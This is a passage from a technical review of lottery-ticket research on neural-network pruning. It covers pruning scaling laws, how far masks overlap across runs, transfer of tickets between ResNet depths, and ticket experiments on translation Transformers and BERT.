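The formula also has two known faults at the densities where tickets are most interesting. Light pruning often lowers the error slightly below that of the dense network, but the formula cannot predict lower error at lower density, so it treats this dip as flat. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute a bias of about 1% to this. They also used the same shape for both bends in the curve, although the lower bend need not be as gradual as the upper one. The best starting size depends on the lower bend, so an error in its shape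 affects that result more than the average fit suggests.

Fitting the law takes much less data than was used to find it. They repeatedly fitted it to small random samples and checked it against all the CIFAR-10 networks. With 40 random pruned networks, or with 15 of the 152 configurations each pruned all the way down, the mean and spread of the deviation varied by only about one percentage point from sample to sample. But the samples covered the whole range of sizes, so the test shows that the law can make predictions within that range, which is easier than predicting larger networks.

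### Predicting larger networks from small ones

The most useful test for a developer is whether a law fitted to small networks can predict how large ones will prune. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They fitted the law to four networks, with widths of 1/8 and 1/4 and depths of 14 and 20, and used it to predict the pruned errors of all the larger networks, up to sixteen times as wide as the widest in the fit. The spread of the deviations stayed under 6%, but their mean rose from under 1% to under 7%. The predictions still followed the pattern of the true errors, but with a larger overall bias. These percentages are relative, so at a true error of 10%, a bias of 7% is 0.7 percentage points.

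That is a respectable result from four small networks. However, even the largest of the larger networks, a ResNet-20 at width 4, has only about 4 million weights, which is small by current standards. The formula also requires the dense error of each larger network, which takes a lot of compute to measure at real scale. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021) presents a separate law that predicts the error of dense networks from their weight count and the size of the training set. That law could estimate the dense error, but its prediction errors would add to those of the pruning law.

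Rosenfeld and colleagues could not get a stable extrapolation on ImageNet and left the problem to future work. The dips in error after light pruning were larger there, especially with reduced training sets, and small distortions of this kind in the fitted networks become large ones in the predictions. The law describes ImageNet networks well up to the standard ResNet-50, but there is no good reason yet to trust it for a network ten times that size.

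### What a law for tickets would need

The law describes the error that IMP reaches. It doesn't show how much of that performance depends on having the right mask or the right starting weights, because the sweep has no random masks or random reinitialization. A power law in density is not by itself a sign of a lottery ticket, since a randomly pruned ResNet may well follow a similar curve, though its low-error plateau would be shorter and its power law might be steeper.

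Running the controls through the same sweep would help show how the tickets' advantage changes with scale. If random masks gave the same $\gamma$, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ but a larger $p'$, a ticket in the power-law region would need fewer weights than a random mask by the same factor at every width. A smaller $\psi$ for random masks would mean that the advantage grows as networks widen, and a larger $\psi$ would mean that it shrinks. The sweep would also have to vary the rewinding point. All the networks were rewound to epoch 10, which is 6% of training on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet, so the law provides no evidence on whether tickets exist at initialization.

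One result hints that pruning does more than make a network smaller. Dense networks also have a plateau and a power law when their width varies, but when Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted the dense law to pruned networks, it got the lower bend noticeably wrong. They did not explain the difference. In the thesis, Rosenfeld nevertheless conjectures that tickets would scale by the same dynamics as dense networks if they could be found in advance. The pruning sweep doesn't test this, since every mask in it came from training the larger network first.

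### Later laws

A later theoretical paper, *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026), analyses a simplified network that is trained at full width and then cut down to its strongest components. With enough training data, cutting has no effect until the number of components falls below a threshold, after which the error follows a power law. This matches the low plateau and the straight line in Rosenfeld and colleagues' curves, although the method removes whole directions in the network's weights rather than single connections.

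*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) derives that compression could, in principle, make the error fall as a stretched exponential of the number of parameters, which is faster than any power law. Its numerical demonstration compresses datasets, so the result is some way from a practical pruning method. If the theory carries over to pruning, the slope $\gamma$ is specific to IMP, and a better search could improve on it.

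*Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) bears more directly on the best starting size. It fitted a law to sparse Transformers for images and text. For a fixed number of remaining weights, the best sparsity rose with the amount of training data. Higher sparsity at the same weight count means a larger full-size network, so a network that is too large to start from on a small dataset may be the right size on a bigger one. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which may partly explain the penalty for starting too large. The language-model law in *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) resembles the ResNet law in another respect. In the language-model law, sparsity changes the constants that multiply the best model size and the best amount of data, but not the exponents with which they grow as the compute budget increases.

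## How far masks agree across runs and architectures

Two tickets can have the same density and accuracy but keep different weights. Comparing their masks helps show whether IMP finds the same subnetwork each time or a new one, and whether a mask from a small network is useful in a larger one.

### Counting shared weights

The simplest measure of mask overlap is the share of one mask's kept weights that the other also keeps. If two masks of density $d$ are unrelated, each weight in one has a chance $d$ of being in the other, so they share a fraction $d$ of their kept weights. Many papers use the Jaccard score instead, which divides the weights kept by both masks by the weights kept by either:

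$$J = \frac{|m_1 \cap m_2|}{|m_1 \cup m_2|}, \qquad \text{with a chance level of } \frac{d}{2-d}.$$

The Jaccard distance is $1 - J$. The Hamming distance is the fraction of all positions where the two masks differ. For unrelated masks, this fraction is $2d(1-d)$. The table gives the chance level of each measure.

| Density of both masks | Kept weights in common | Jaccard score | Hamming distance |
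|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.333 | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.111 | 32% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.053 | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.026 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 | 2% |

An overlap of 10% is therefore no more than chance at 10% density, but ten times chance at 1%.

These figures assume that every layer has the same density. IMP often ranks the weights of all layers together, which leaves some layers much denser than others, so the overlap expected by chance has to be calculated from the density of each layer. Suppose one layer holds a tenth of the weights and keeps 55% of them, while the other layers keep 5%. The overall density is still 10%, but two unrelated masks with these layer densities would share about a third of their kept weights.

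Low overlap can also be misleading because of permutation symmetry. Randomly reordering the units in a ticket's wide hidden layers leaves its function unchanged, but the new mask overlaps with the old one in those layers at roughly the chance level. Raw overlap between networks with different random starts is therefore weak evidence of whether they learned different solutions. Masks transfer better once the units are lined up, so masks from separate runs must have more in common than raw overlap shows.

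### Seeds, tasks and pruning methods

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, measured mask overlap between runs with different starting weights and between repeated runs with the same starting weights. They used a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, drew five sets of starting weights, and pruned five times from each set without fixing the order of the training data.

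Even with identical starting weights, the masks overlapped about as much as unrelated masks would. For the small network on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, Jaccard scores in the two largest layers clustered around 5%, the level expected by chance. Scores in small layers varied more, as they would by chance. At 50% sparsity, roughly 7% of a ticket's weights appeared in all five masks from one start, compared with 6.25% for five unrelated masks.

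Grosse and Backes pruned in large steps and trained for only 15 epochs per round. At the sparsities they compared, the small networks had already lost some accuracy, so not all of these masks belong to winning tickets. ResNet-18 kept its accuracy better and showed the same pattern.

They also asked whether the tickets were all one network with its units reordered, and rejected this because no two tickets gave identical outputs. That rules out only exact reorderings. Two tickets could have closely matching units in different positions and still give slightly different outputs because they were trained on the data in a different order.

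When Grosse and Backes removed some of the randomness from training, overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different datasets. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, used the same random seed in every comparison because reordered units would make other comparisons hard to interpret. They pruned LeNet (here a small convolutional network) on handwritten digits with several methods, some of which removed single weights and others whole channels.

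The masks grew less alike with every round, and Paganini and Forde concluded that one network contains several good subnetworks with little or no overlap. The accuracies support a narrower claim. After ten rounds, removing the smallest individual weights gave 96.5% accuracy, and a hybrid that removed whole channels only in the convolutional layers gave 96.9%. Methods that removed channels throughout the network had fallen to about 82%, so their masks are not evidence of alternative winning tickets. Resetting the surviving weights after each round also produced quite different masks from continuing to train them.

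*Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) compared masks across tasks, starting from identical weights. At about 99% sparsity, LeNet masks found on different datasets shared 6% to 10% of their kept weights. That is well above the simple chance level of 1%, though uneven layer densities probably account for some of the difference.

They also pruned LeNet for two rounds on each of five datasets and kept only the weights that survived on all five. This left about 15% of the network. Five unrelated masks of the same density would have left about 11% if all layers were equally dense. The shared subnetwork trained about as well as ordinary tickets of similar sparsity, so the agreement between masks is useful, though small.

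One reason masks agree is that a weight that starts far from zero is more likely to end far from zero. Paganini and Forde found that surviving weights tended to have larger starting values, which should make masks from runs with the same starting weights agree more often than chance. The near-chance overlap that Grosse and Backes found is therefore a little surprising. Perhaps their weights moved far enough during training to erase the effect of their starting values.

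Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, removed the randomness by pruning ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet three times from the same starting weights with identical training. They changed only how they compared weights in different layers. At 96.5% sparsity the tickets scored 48.7%, 49.8% and 49.4%, close to the dense network's 49.5%, yet they had only 9.3% of their kept weights in common. The overlap expected by chance is about 3.5% for two masks and 0.1% for three, ignoring differences in density between layers. Much of the agreement was in layers that pruning leaves fairly dense, such as the first, where the tickets shared 69% of their remaining weights.

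Vandersmissen and Oramas then kept the starting values of the shared weights, redrew all the others, and pruned again. The shared weights survived more often than expected, by 8.5% to 70% in the first few convolutional layers and by more than 400% in the output layer. So although most of a ticket's weights are replaceable, a minority do seem to have starting values that help them survive whatever the other weights are.

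No published study appears to plot mask overlap against network width. The nearest result is from Paganini and Forde, who found that in VGG-11 the fraction of weights that survived on all five tasks fell rapidly as layers got larger. But pruning across all layers at once removes a larger fraction of the weights in large layers, so this fraction would fall even if the masks were unrelated. Testing the effect of width properly would require training pairs of networks at several widths, aligning their units, and comparing the mask overlap in each layer with the overlap expected by chance. Adnan and colleagues' accuracy results suggest that aligned masks might agree better in wide networks, but accuracy is only indirect evidence of shared connections.

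### Layer densities and exact connections

*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* partly explains how masks with so little in common can work equally well, by shuffling tickets in three ways. The first shuffle mixed the mask's entries across the whole network, and the second gave every layer the same density. The third, the least disruptive, shuffled entries only within each layer, so each layer kept its density from IMP.

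The tests used ResNet-18, VGG-11 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, each in an ordinary version and a Bayesian one, in which every weight is a probability distribution rather than a single number. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, shuffling the mask's entries across layers or giving every layer the same density removed the ticket's advantage. Shuffling within layers reduced it much less, and keeping the mask but drawing new starting weights reduced it slightly less still. Much of the mask's benefit in these networks therefore comes from how many weights it keeps in each layer, and many different masks can keep the same numbers. The original tickets still performed best, which leaves some role for the exact connections.

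The vision transformer, by contrast, did well only with the ticket's mask and starting weights together, and a shuffle within layers reduced its accuracy about as much as a cruder one. The paper suggests that convolutional layers have a built-in structure suited to images, while a transformer has to learn that structure through its weights. If so, results on mask overlap in convolutional networks may not apply to transformers. But this was one small transformer trained on a small dataset, and developers usually pretrain such models on far more images.

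In a further experiment, tickets from ordinary networks were moved into Bayesian ones, which take roughly three to seven times as long to train. The moved tickets nearly matched the Bayesian networks' own tickets in ResNet and VGG, but fell short of the ordinary ticket in the transformer. The paper also repeats the pruning on ResNet-110, VGG-19 and a larger vision transformer. Accuracy was higher and the curves had a similar shape, except that VGG-19 lost no accuracy even with about 1.2% of its weights left. Those runs track accuracy against sparsity, so they do not show whether larger models rely more on the mask or on the starting weights.

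### When a mask settles

Masks can also be compared within a single run, where the order of the units is not a problem. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Drawing Early-Bird Tickets*, reported that winning tickets can be identified very early in training. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025), which extends the idea to image generators, describes the test:

1. Train the dense network for a short time.
2. Work out which mask pruning would give at this point, and add it to a short queue of recent masks.
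3. Measure the Hamming distances between the masks in the queue.
4. If they are all below a threshold, prune the network and train what is left to the end. Otherwise, continue dense training.

Finding an early-bird ticket takes one partial round of training instead of many full rounds. According to *OrthoReg* (2020), a tenth of the usual epochs can be enough. However, early-bird tickets are usually found by pruning whole channels in one shot. *OrthoReg* treats 75% pruning as extreme for them, while tickets found by pruning individual weights often reach 90% or more. A ranking of a few thousand channels probably also settles sooner than a ranking of millions of weights.

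For single weights, Paganini and Forde compared LeNet masks taken after 1 epoch and after 30. Most of the large changes in rank, including moves from the smallest quarter of weights to the largest, happened in the first few epochs. Smaller changes continued later, and Paganini and Forde thought these might still matter for choosing a good mask.

The threshold needs care at high sparsity. At 5% density, two unrelated masks differ in only 9.5% of positions, so a threshold of 10% would accept them as settled. The Jaccard distance avoids this, because it ignores the many positions that both masks have removed. *LOFT* (2022) takes another route and compares how training ranks all the filters in a layer, by adding up how far each has moved in the ranking:

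$$F(\sigma) = \sum_i |i - \sigma(i)|.$$

Here $i$ is a filter's earlier rank and $\sigma(i)$ is its later rank. *LOFT* uses a version that weights some positions more than others. The sum does not depend on a chosen density, so it can detect rank changes that leave the mask unchanged.

It is still unclear whether masks settle later in larger networks. Researchers have looked for early-bird tickets in many architectures, and *Early Transformers* (2024) measures the distance between masks from consecutive epochs in vision transformers and in language models during fine-tuning. But these models also differ in task and training schedule, which makes their settling times hard to compare. The stability tests suggest that a fixed share of training will not suit every network, since ResNet-50 on ImageNet became stable to SGD noise much later than ResNet-20 did. This is only weak evidence about masks,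 because a network can keep the same mask for several epochs without being stable to SGD noise. Training networks of several widths on the same data and schedule would give a clearer answer.

### What one round passes to the next

Only the mask carries over from one round of IMP to the next. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studied what information the mask holds. It treated each setting of a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. A mask fixes some weights at zero, which confines training to a flat slice of that space. Each trained solution is surrounded by a region of points with equally low error, and a straight line from the solution can reach them without crossing a barrier of higher error.

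They hypothesize that a round of pruning succeeds or fails depending on whether the new mask's slice cuts through the region around the current solution. If it does, training inside the slice can return to that region.

The experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When ResNet-50 was rewound to step 0 or step 1,250, the solutions from successive pruning rounds did not match the dense network's accuracy, and error rose along the straight line between them. When it was rewound to step 5,000, the solutions matched the dense network and error stayed low along the line between successive ones. ResNet-20 showed the same change between rewinding steps 250 and 2,000. Successive solutions stopped being connected by low-error lines at the sparsity where the tickets stopped matching the dense network. With the later rewinding point, ResNet-50 lost about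 90% of its weights with no loss of accuracy, compared with the 79% sparsity Frankle and colleagues reached in 2019.

The evidence is stronger for successful rounds than for failed ones. If training ends in the old region, the slice must cut through it. If training ends elsewhere, the slice may have missed the region, or SGD may have failed to reach it. Paul and colleagues did find that SGD is good at returning to the region from a suitable rewinding point. Two networks as far apart as the starting points of successive rounds still trained to the same low-error region.

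This geometry also explains why the loop removes so few weights at a time. In early rounds, setting the smallest 20% of weights to zero leaves the network inside the region. In later rounds it pushes the network out, and retraining brings it back unless too many weights were removed at once. Flatter regions allow larger cuts, and removing small weights moves the network in flatter directions than removing random ones. Retraining also produces new small weights to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning between rounds, which continues at the final low learning rate, does not do this well and so fails to find good tickets.

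The solution from each pruning round connects to the next, but on ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found a barrier between the earliest matching solution and the last one. This qualifies Maene and colleagues' view that tickets retrain to old solutions, because over many rounds the solutions can drift away from the first one.

This account may also explain why masks from separate runs overlap so little. Each mask points back to the region its own run reached, and before a network is stable, a different order of training data leads to a different region. If so, runs that branch from a later, stable point should have more similar masks. Grosse and Backes branched their runs at the start of training, which does not test this prediction. Training settings also affect the mask. *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective* (2022) found that masks made with a small learning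 rate suit weights near their starting values, and that at high sparsity these masks gain little or even lose accuracy when training uses a large rate.

### Stretching a ticket to another depth

Although a mask is closely tied to its own run, *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can be moved between networks that differ only in depth. A ResNet consists of a few stages, each starting with a block that shrinks the image, followed by several similar blocks. Each stage has two of these later blocks in ResNet-20 and four in ResNet-32.

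To extend a ticket from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32, Chen and colleagues copied the two later blocks of each stage, along with their masks and rewound weights. They left the first block of each stage and the network's input and output layers unchanged. Placing the copies as a group after the originals worked about as well as placing each copy next to its original. To adapt a ticket to a shallower network, they dropped blocks.

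The table gives their ImageNet results at 73.8% sparsity. The last column uses IMP's mask for the target network with new weights.

| Target network | Dense | Own IMP ticket | Ticket from ResNet-18 | Ticket from ResNet-26 | Ticket from ResNet-34 | Own mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.96% | – | – | 68.17% | 68.08% | 62.88% |
| ResNet-26 | 72.56% | 72.94% | 71.29% | – | 72.47% | 66.97% |
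| ResNet-34 | 73.77% | 74.20% | 71.86% | 73.37% | – | 68.36% |

Tickets stretched to ResNet-34 from smaller networks perform well without going through IMP themselves. The ticket from ResNet-26 comes within 0.4 points of the dense network and recovers 86% of the gap between new weights and ResNet-34's own ticket. The ticket from ResNet-18 recovers 60%.

On CIFAR-10, transfer also worked best between similar depths. Tickets from ResNet-14 nearly matched IMP in ResNet-20, but in ResNet-44 and ResNet-56 they did no better than masks chosen before training. Tickets from networks of similar depth were also more stable to SGD noise. When Chen and colleagues mixed the weights of two trained copies of a transferred ResNet-32 ticket, accuracy fell by up to 8.7 points for a ticket from ResNet-20 and up to 69.7 points for one from ResNet-14.

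Transferring a ticket this way moves the early weights along with the mask, so the units stay in the right order and the mask still fits them. When Chen and colleagues stretched only the mask from ResNet-32 to ResNet-56 and drew new weights, the network did worse at high sparsity. Copying whole blocks also keeps every layer the same width. A wider target would need new units and connections inside each layer, and these experiments do not show how to choose them.

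How much computation a transferred ticket saves depends on how many networks share it. Finding the ResNet-26 ticket and then training all three sparse networks took about 3.4 times the computation of training a dense ResNet-34. RigL, which trains a sparse network from the start and moves its connections during training, took about 3.0 times for the same three networks and reached higher accuracy on two of them. But each additional ResNet-34 would take 0.26 times the computation of dense training with the transferred ticket, compared with 1.30 times with RigL.

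Redman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Universality of Winning Tickets*, tried to explain why small ResNets make poor sources. They borrowed from renormalization, a method physicists use to find out which details of a system still matter as they describe it more and more coarsely. Pruning plays the part of the coarser description. For each block $i$, they added up the sizes of its surviving weights after round $n$ and divided by the total for the network:

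$$M_i(n) = \frac{\text{total magnitude left in block } i}{\text{total magnitude left in the network}}.$$

If this share changes by a constant factor per round, a single exponent $\sigma_i$ describes the block. The share grows as pruning proceeds if $\sigma_i$ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The table summarizes the exponents for the first stage of each network on CIFAR-10, except for the block that Chen and colleagues never copied.

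| Network | Blocks measured | Lowest $\sigma$ | Highest $\sigma$ | Blocks with $\sigma$ at or below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | none |
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.26 | none |
| ResNet-32 | 4 | −0.04 | 0.26 | the first |
| ResNet-44 | 6 | −0.03 | 0.23 | the first and second |
| ResNet-56 | 8 | −0.10 | 0.25 | the second |

In the larger networks, pruning affects one or two early blocks differently from the others. Copying the only available block of ResNet-14 gives every block in the target the same high exponent, so in some places the stretched ticket keeps more weight than IMP would have. Redman and colleagues conclude that the less uniform structure of large ResNets complicates the transfer of tickets from small ones.

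The explanation fits the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 transfers, but it was proposed after those results, and part of the contrast follows from the architectures. ResNet-14 has one copied block per stage, so its exponents cannot vary within a stage, and ResNet-20 has only two. The pattern also changes in the third stage, where no exponents are clearly positive. Redman and colleagues hoped that similar exponents would predict, without further experiments, which tickets transfer. Yet ResNet-50 tickets transfer between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 even though the last exponent is −0.68 on one and −0.05 on the other, in a single run of each. Because the exponents describe whole blocks, two masks could also have the same exponents without sharing any connections.

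## Tickets in BERT and translation models

Gale and colleagues' Transformer tickets failed in 2019, either because each mask came from a single gradual pruning run or because the weights were reset to their values at step 0. Two groups soon ran the full loop on translation Transformers and tested both explanations. Others ran it on BERT, a language model already trained on a huge amount of text before the ticket experiment begins, which changes what researchers can conclude from a ticket.

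### Translation models trained from random weights

Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages*, trained Transformers to translate English into German. They removed 20% of the weights per round and rewound the rest to their values at step 1,000 of 50,000. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale of 0 to 100. As a control, they trained subnetworks of the same size from random starting weights. A ticket counted as winning if it beat this control, even if it fell short of the dense network.

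They tested two sizes, Transformer Base and Transformer Big. The weight count for Base comes from *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (Brix, Bahar and Ney, 2020), which used the same design.

| Network | Weights | BLEU | Difference from dense Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, dense | about 60 million | 27.6 | – |
| Big, dense | 210 million | 29.3 | +1.7 |
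| Big, ticket at 67% sparsity | about 70 million | 28.9 | +1.3 |

The ticket from Big has only slightly more weights than dense Base, yet it keeps about three-quarters of Big's lead over Base. Width alone may explain some of that, as in Golubeva and colleagues' image networks. Tickets clearly beat the control at both sizes, but Yu and colleagues give the pruned Base scores only as a graph, so it is hard to tell whether the ticket's advantage grew or shrank with size.

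Dropping either iterative pruning or rewinding made the tickets worse, and iterative pruning mattered more. The choice of which weights to prune also mattered. A Transformer stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment. When Yu and colleagues pruned every layer except the embeddings, the randomly initialized control's score fell much faster, while the ticket's declined slowly. So a randomly initialized subnetwork can look robust just because much of the pruning removed embedding weights it didn't need.

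Brix and colleagues trained the 60-million-weight Transformer for 500,000 steps. They compared resetting the weights to step 0, rewinding them to step 25,000, and pruning gradually within a single run. The table gives each method's BLEU scores for English to German, averaged over two runs. The dense network scored 26.8.

| Sparsity | Reset to step 0 | Rewound to step 25,000 | Rewound, signs only | Gradual pruning |
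|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.2 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| 40% | 25.8 | 27.1 | 26.8 | 26.5 |
| 60% | 24.9 | 26.4 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| 80% | 23.2 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| 90% | 20.9 | 21.7 | 21.6 | 22.9 |
| 95% | 18.1 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

Resetting loses 0.6 points at only 20% sparsity, even with repeated rounds of pruning, so a better search for masks alone would probably not have made Gale and colleagues' Transformer tickets succeed. With rewinding, the network stays close to the dense score up to about 50% or 60% sparsity. The result was similar for English to French, where the rewound network scored 39.0 at 60% sparsity, against 39.3 for the dense network.

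At 95% sparsity, rewinding does worse than resetting, probably because of an unusual choice in the procedure. Brix and colleagues took the rewound weights from the latest sparse run instead of the original dense one, and the weights grew with every round, eventually passing 100. Rewinding to step 12,500 or 37,500, or not rewinding, gave similar results, which fits Maene and colleagues' doubts about returning weights to earlier values at all.

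For the "signs only" column, Brix and colleagues kept the sign of each weight at step 25,000 and gave every weight in a layer the same magnitude. Up to 70% sparsity, this worked about as well as keeping the exact values. Assigning the signs at random at 50% sparsity lowered the score from 26.7 to 24.6. Much of the useful information in the early weights therefore seems to be in their signs, although the researchers note that an earlier study of larger image networks found signs alone insufficient. They did not test random masks, so their results don't show how much the choice of connections contributed.

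At about 70% sparsity, their 60-million-weight network lost 4.5% of its BLEU score, while Yu and colleagues' 210-million-weight network lost about 1% at 67%. The larger model may therefore tolerate more pruning, but the two groups used different training schedules and rewinding procedures.

Smaller text networks are easier to prune. Yu and colleagues removed up to 90% of the weights from a two-layer LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time, without a noticeable loss in performance. In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) pruned a convolutional network that sorts product reviews into positive and negative. Judging by its layer sizes, it had about 4 million weights. Up to about 96% sparsity, tickets reset to step 0 did no better than the same masks with new weights. Beyond that, the networks with new weights became unstable,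 while the reset tickets continued to perform well even above 99.9%. As with VGG-16, the original weights made a difference only after pruning had removed most of the network's spare capacity.

### When the starting weights are already trained

BERT is first pretrained to predict hidden words in a large collection of text, which is called masked language modelling. Developers then fine-tune it for a particular task by training it further on a smaller labelled dataset. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) used BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, and treated the pretrained weights as the starting point. After each round of fine-tuning, they removed 10% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their pretrained values.

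"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks" calls its successful subnetworks winning tickets "at initialization", but that initialization comes from a million steps of dense pretraining. Fine-tuning takes about 37,000 steps on the paper's largest task and only 234 on one of the smallest. The rewinding version of the hypothesis requires the rewinding step $k$ to be much smaller than the total training time. If pretraining counts as part of training, $k$ here is at least 27 times the length of fine-tuning.

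A ticket found at pretrained weights therefore shows that a developer could remove many of BERT's weights before fine-tuning without losing accuracy. It is not evidence that a randomly initialized BERT contains a small network that could have learned language on its own. *BnBERT-iPET* (2026), which prunes a Bengali version of BERT, still defines a winning ticket by its pretrained weights.

The next table shows six of Chen and colleagues' eleven tasks. A subnetwork counted as a ticket if its score came within one standard deviation of the dense model's. The last column gives the highest sparsity at which the subnetwork's average score equalled or beat the dense model's.

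| Task | Sparsity | Dense | Ticket | Random mask | Ticket's mask, new random weights | Sparsity under the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 70% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 80.2 | 50% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 40% |
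| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 20% |
| Masked language modelling | 70% | 63.5 | 63.2 | 32.3 | 14.4 | 50% |

Chen and colleagues report tickets at 40% to 90% sparsity, but the upper figure is doubtful. Only two tasks, QQP and WNLI, reach 90%. On QQP, the figure drops to 70% under the stricter test. WNLI is a tiny dataset on which dense BERT scores 54.9%, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer, so a pruned model can match that score without having learned anything. On the remaining tasks, sparsity ranges from 40% to 70%, or from 20% to 70% under the stricter test.

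The control with new random weights is also harder to interpret in BERT than in image networks, where it replaces one random draw with another. In BERT it discards all of pretraining, so a large drop in performance is expected and does not show that the ticket depends on its particular weights. A fairer control would apply the mask to a BERT from a separate pretraining run, with the units lined up as in Adnan and colleagues' experiments.

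The random mask is a better test because it keeps the pretrained values, and it does far worse than the ticket. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler mask, which removes the smallest half of the pretrained weights without any further training to choose them. This mask does much better than a random one. The table shows how far its scores were from the dense model's after fine-tuning.

| Task | Training examples | Mask from the task's own IMP run | Mask from the pretrained weights |
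|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
| QQP | 364,000 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | −0.7 | −3.1 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 3,700 | −0.2 | −8.8 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 2,500 | −0.9 | −7.2 |

Running the pruning loop added nothing on the two large tasks at 50% sparsity, but it prevented a loss of several points on the three small ones. Much of the ticket's lead over a random mask may therefore come from simply keeping the large pretrained weights.

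Chen and colleagues found that BERT masks from different fine-tuning tasks shared more than 90% of their pruned weights, unlike the masks from Grosse and Backes' image networks. Starting from the same pretrained weights helps explain the overlap, because fine-tuning is probably too short to change the weights' ranking much.

Despite this overlap, a mask found on one task often did poorly on others. The exception was the mask found by running IMP on masked language modelling, which matched or beat each task's own mask at 70% sparsity. Chen and colleagues call it universal, but it did not always match the dense model. On CoLA, it scored 46.7, compared with 39.4 for CoLA's own mask and 54.5 for dense BERT.

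Rewinding to a point partway through fine-tuning did not notably improve results, and it lowered the RTE score by about four points. After a million steps of pretraining, the network is probably already past the unstable early phase that rewinding is meant to skip.

### Whole heads or single weights

Around the same time, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, reported that random subnetworks of BERT-base did nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose random masks failed badly, but the results differ mostly because the two groups removed different parts of the network.

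Each of BERT-base's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and a feed-forward block, which processes each word separately. Prasanna and colleagues pruned the model in two ways. In structured pruning, they removed whole heads and blocks, starting with those that had the least effect on the loss. In magnitude pruning, they removed the smallest individual weights. They stopped when the score fell to 90% of the full model's, returned the surviving weights to their pretrained values, and fine-tuned again.

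They compared these "good" subnetworks with random ones and with "bad" ones, built mainly from the parts that pruning had removed. The averages below are calculated from their scores on eight tasks, leaving out WNLI. The full model averages 81.5.

| What they removed | Good subnetwork | Random subnetwork | Bad subnetwork | Good subnetwork's lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads and blocks | 75.6 | 73.1 | 69.3 | 2.5 |
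| Single weights | 80.6 | 61.5 | 51.3 | 19.1 |

The magnitude pruning result agrees with Chen and colleagues that the choice of weights matters a great deal. Only the structured pruning result supports the title's claim that all tickets are winning, and even the good structured subnetworks average six points below the full model, so few of them would count as matching. The 2.5-point lead is also uncertain, because random structured subnetworks varied widely between runs, by 23 points on CoLA. If anything, the lead is too high, because Prasanna and colleagues chose the good subnetworks using the same data they tested them on.

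A plausible explanation is that an intact head still does what it learned in pretraining, so a random half of the heads includes many useful ones, whereas removing half of the individual weights at random damages every head. Pretraining also matters more than the choice of heads. A randomly initialized BERT with randomly chosen heads and blocks averaged 15 points below the bad structured subnetworks with pretrained weights.

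The choice of heads may matter more in smaller subnetworks. Prasanna and colleagues also kept only the heads and blocks that survived in all five runs, usually 10% to 26% of the model's weights. On six of the eight tasks, these subnetworks scored about two points higher on average than others of the same size. They scored 49 against 15 on CoLA, and 80 against 12 on STS-B, a test of judging how similar two sentences are. But the other subnetworks contained only parts from outside the surviving group, which makes this comparison harsher than an ordinary random control.

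The structured masks were also unstable. Different heads survived when only the random starting values of the final task layer changed. Agreement between the five runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.15 to 0.32. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small changes could reorder them. Chen and colleagues' masks of individual weights were much more consistent, even across tasks.

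### BERT-base and BERT-large

Liang, Zuo and colleagues (2021), in *Super Tickets in Pre-Trained Language Models*, returned to structured pruning but removed much less. They ranked heads and feed-forward layers by importance after fine-tuning, cut the lowest-ranked in one shot, and restored the pretrained weights. They tried eight sparsities and called the subnetwork with the best validation score a super ticket. They ran the experiment on BERT-base and BERT-large, which has about 340 million weights.

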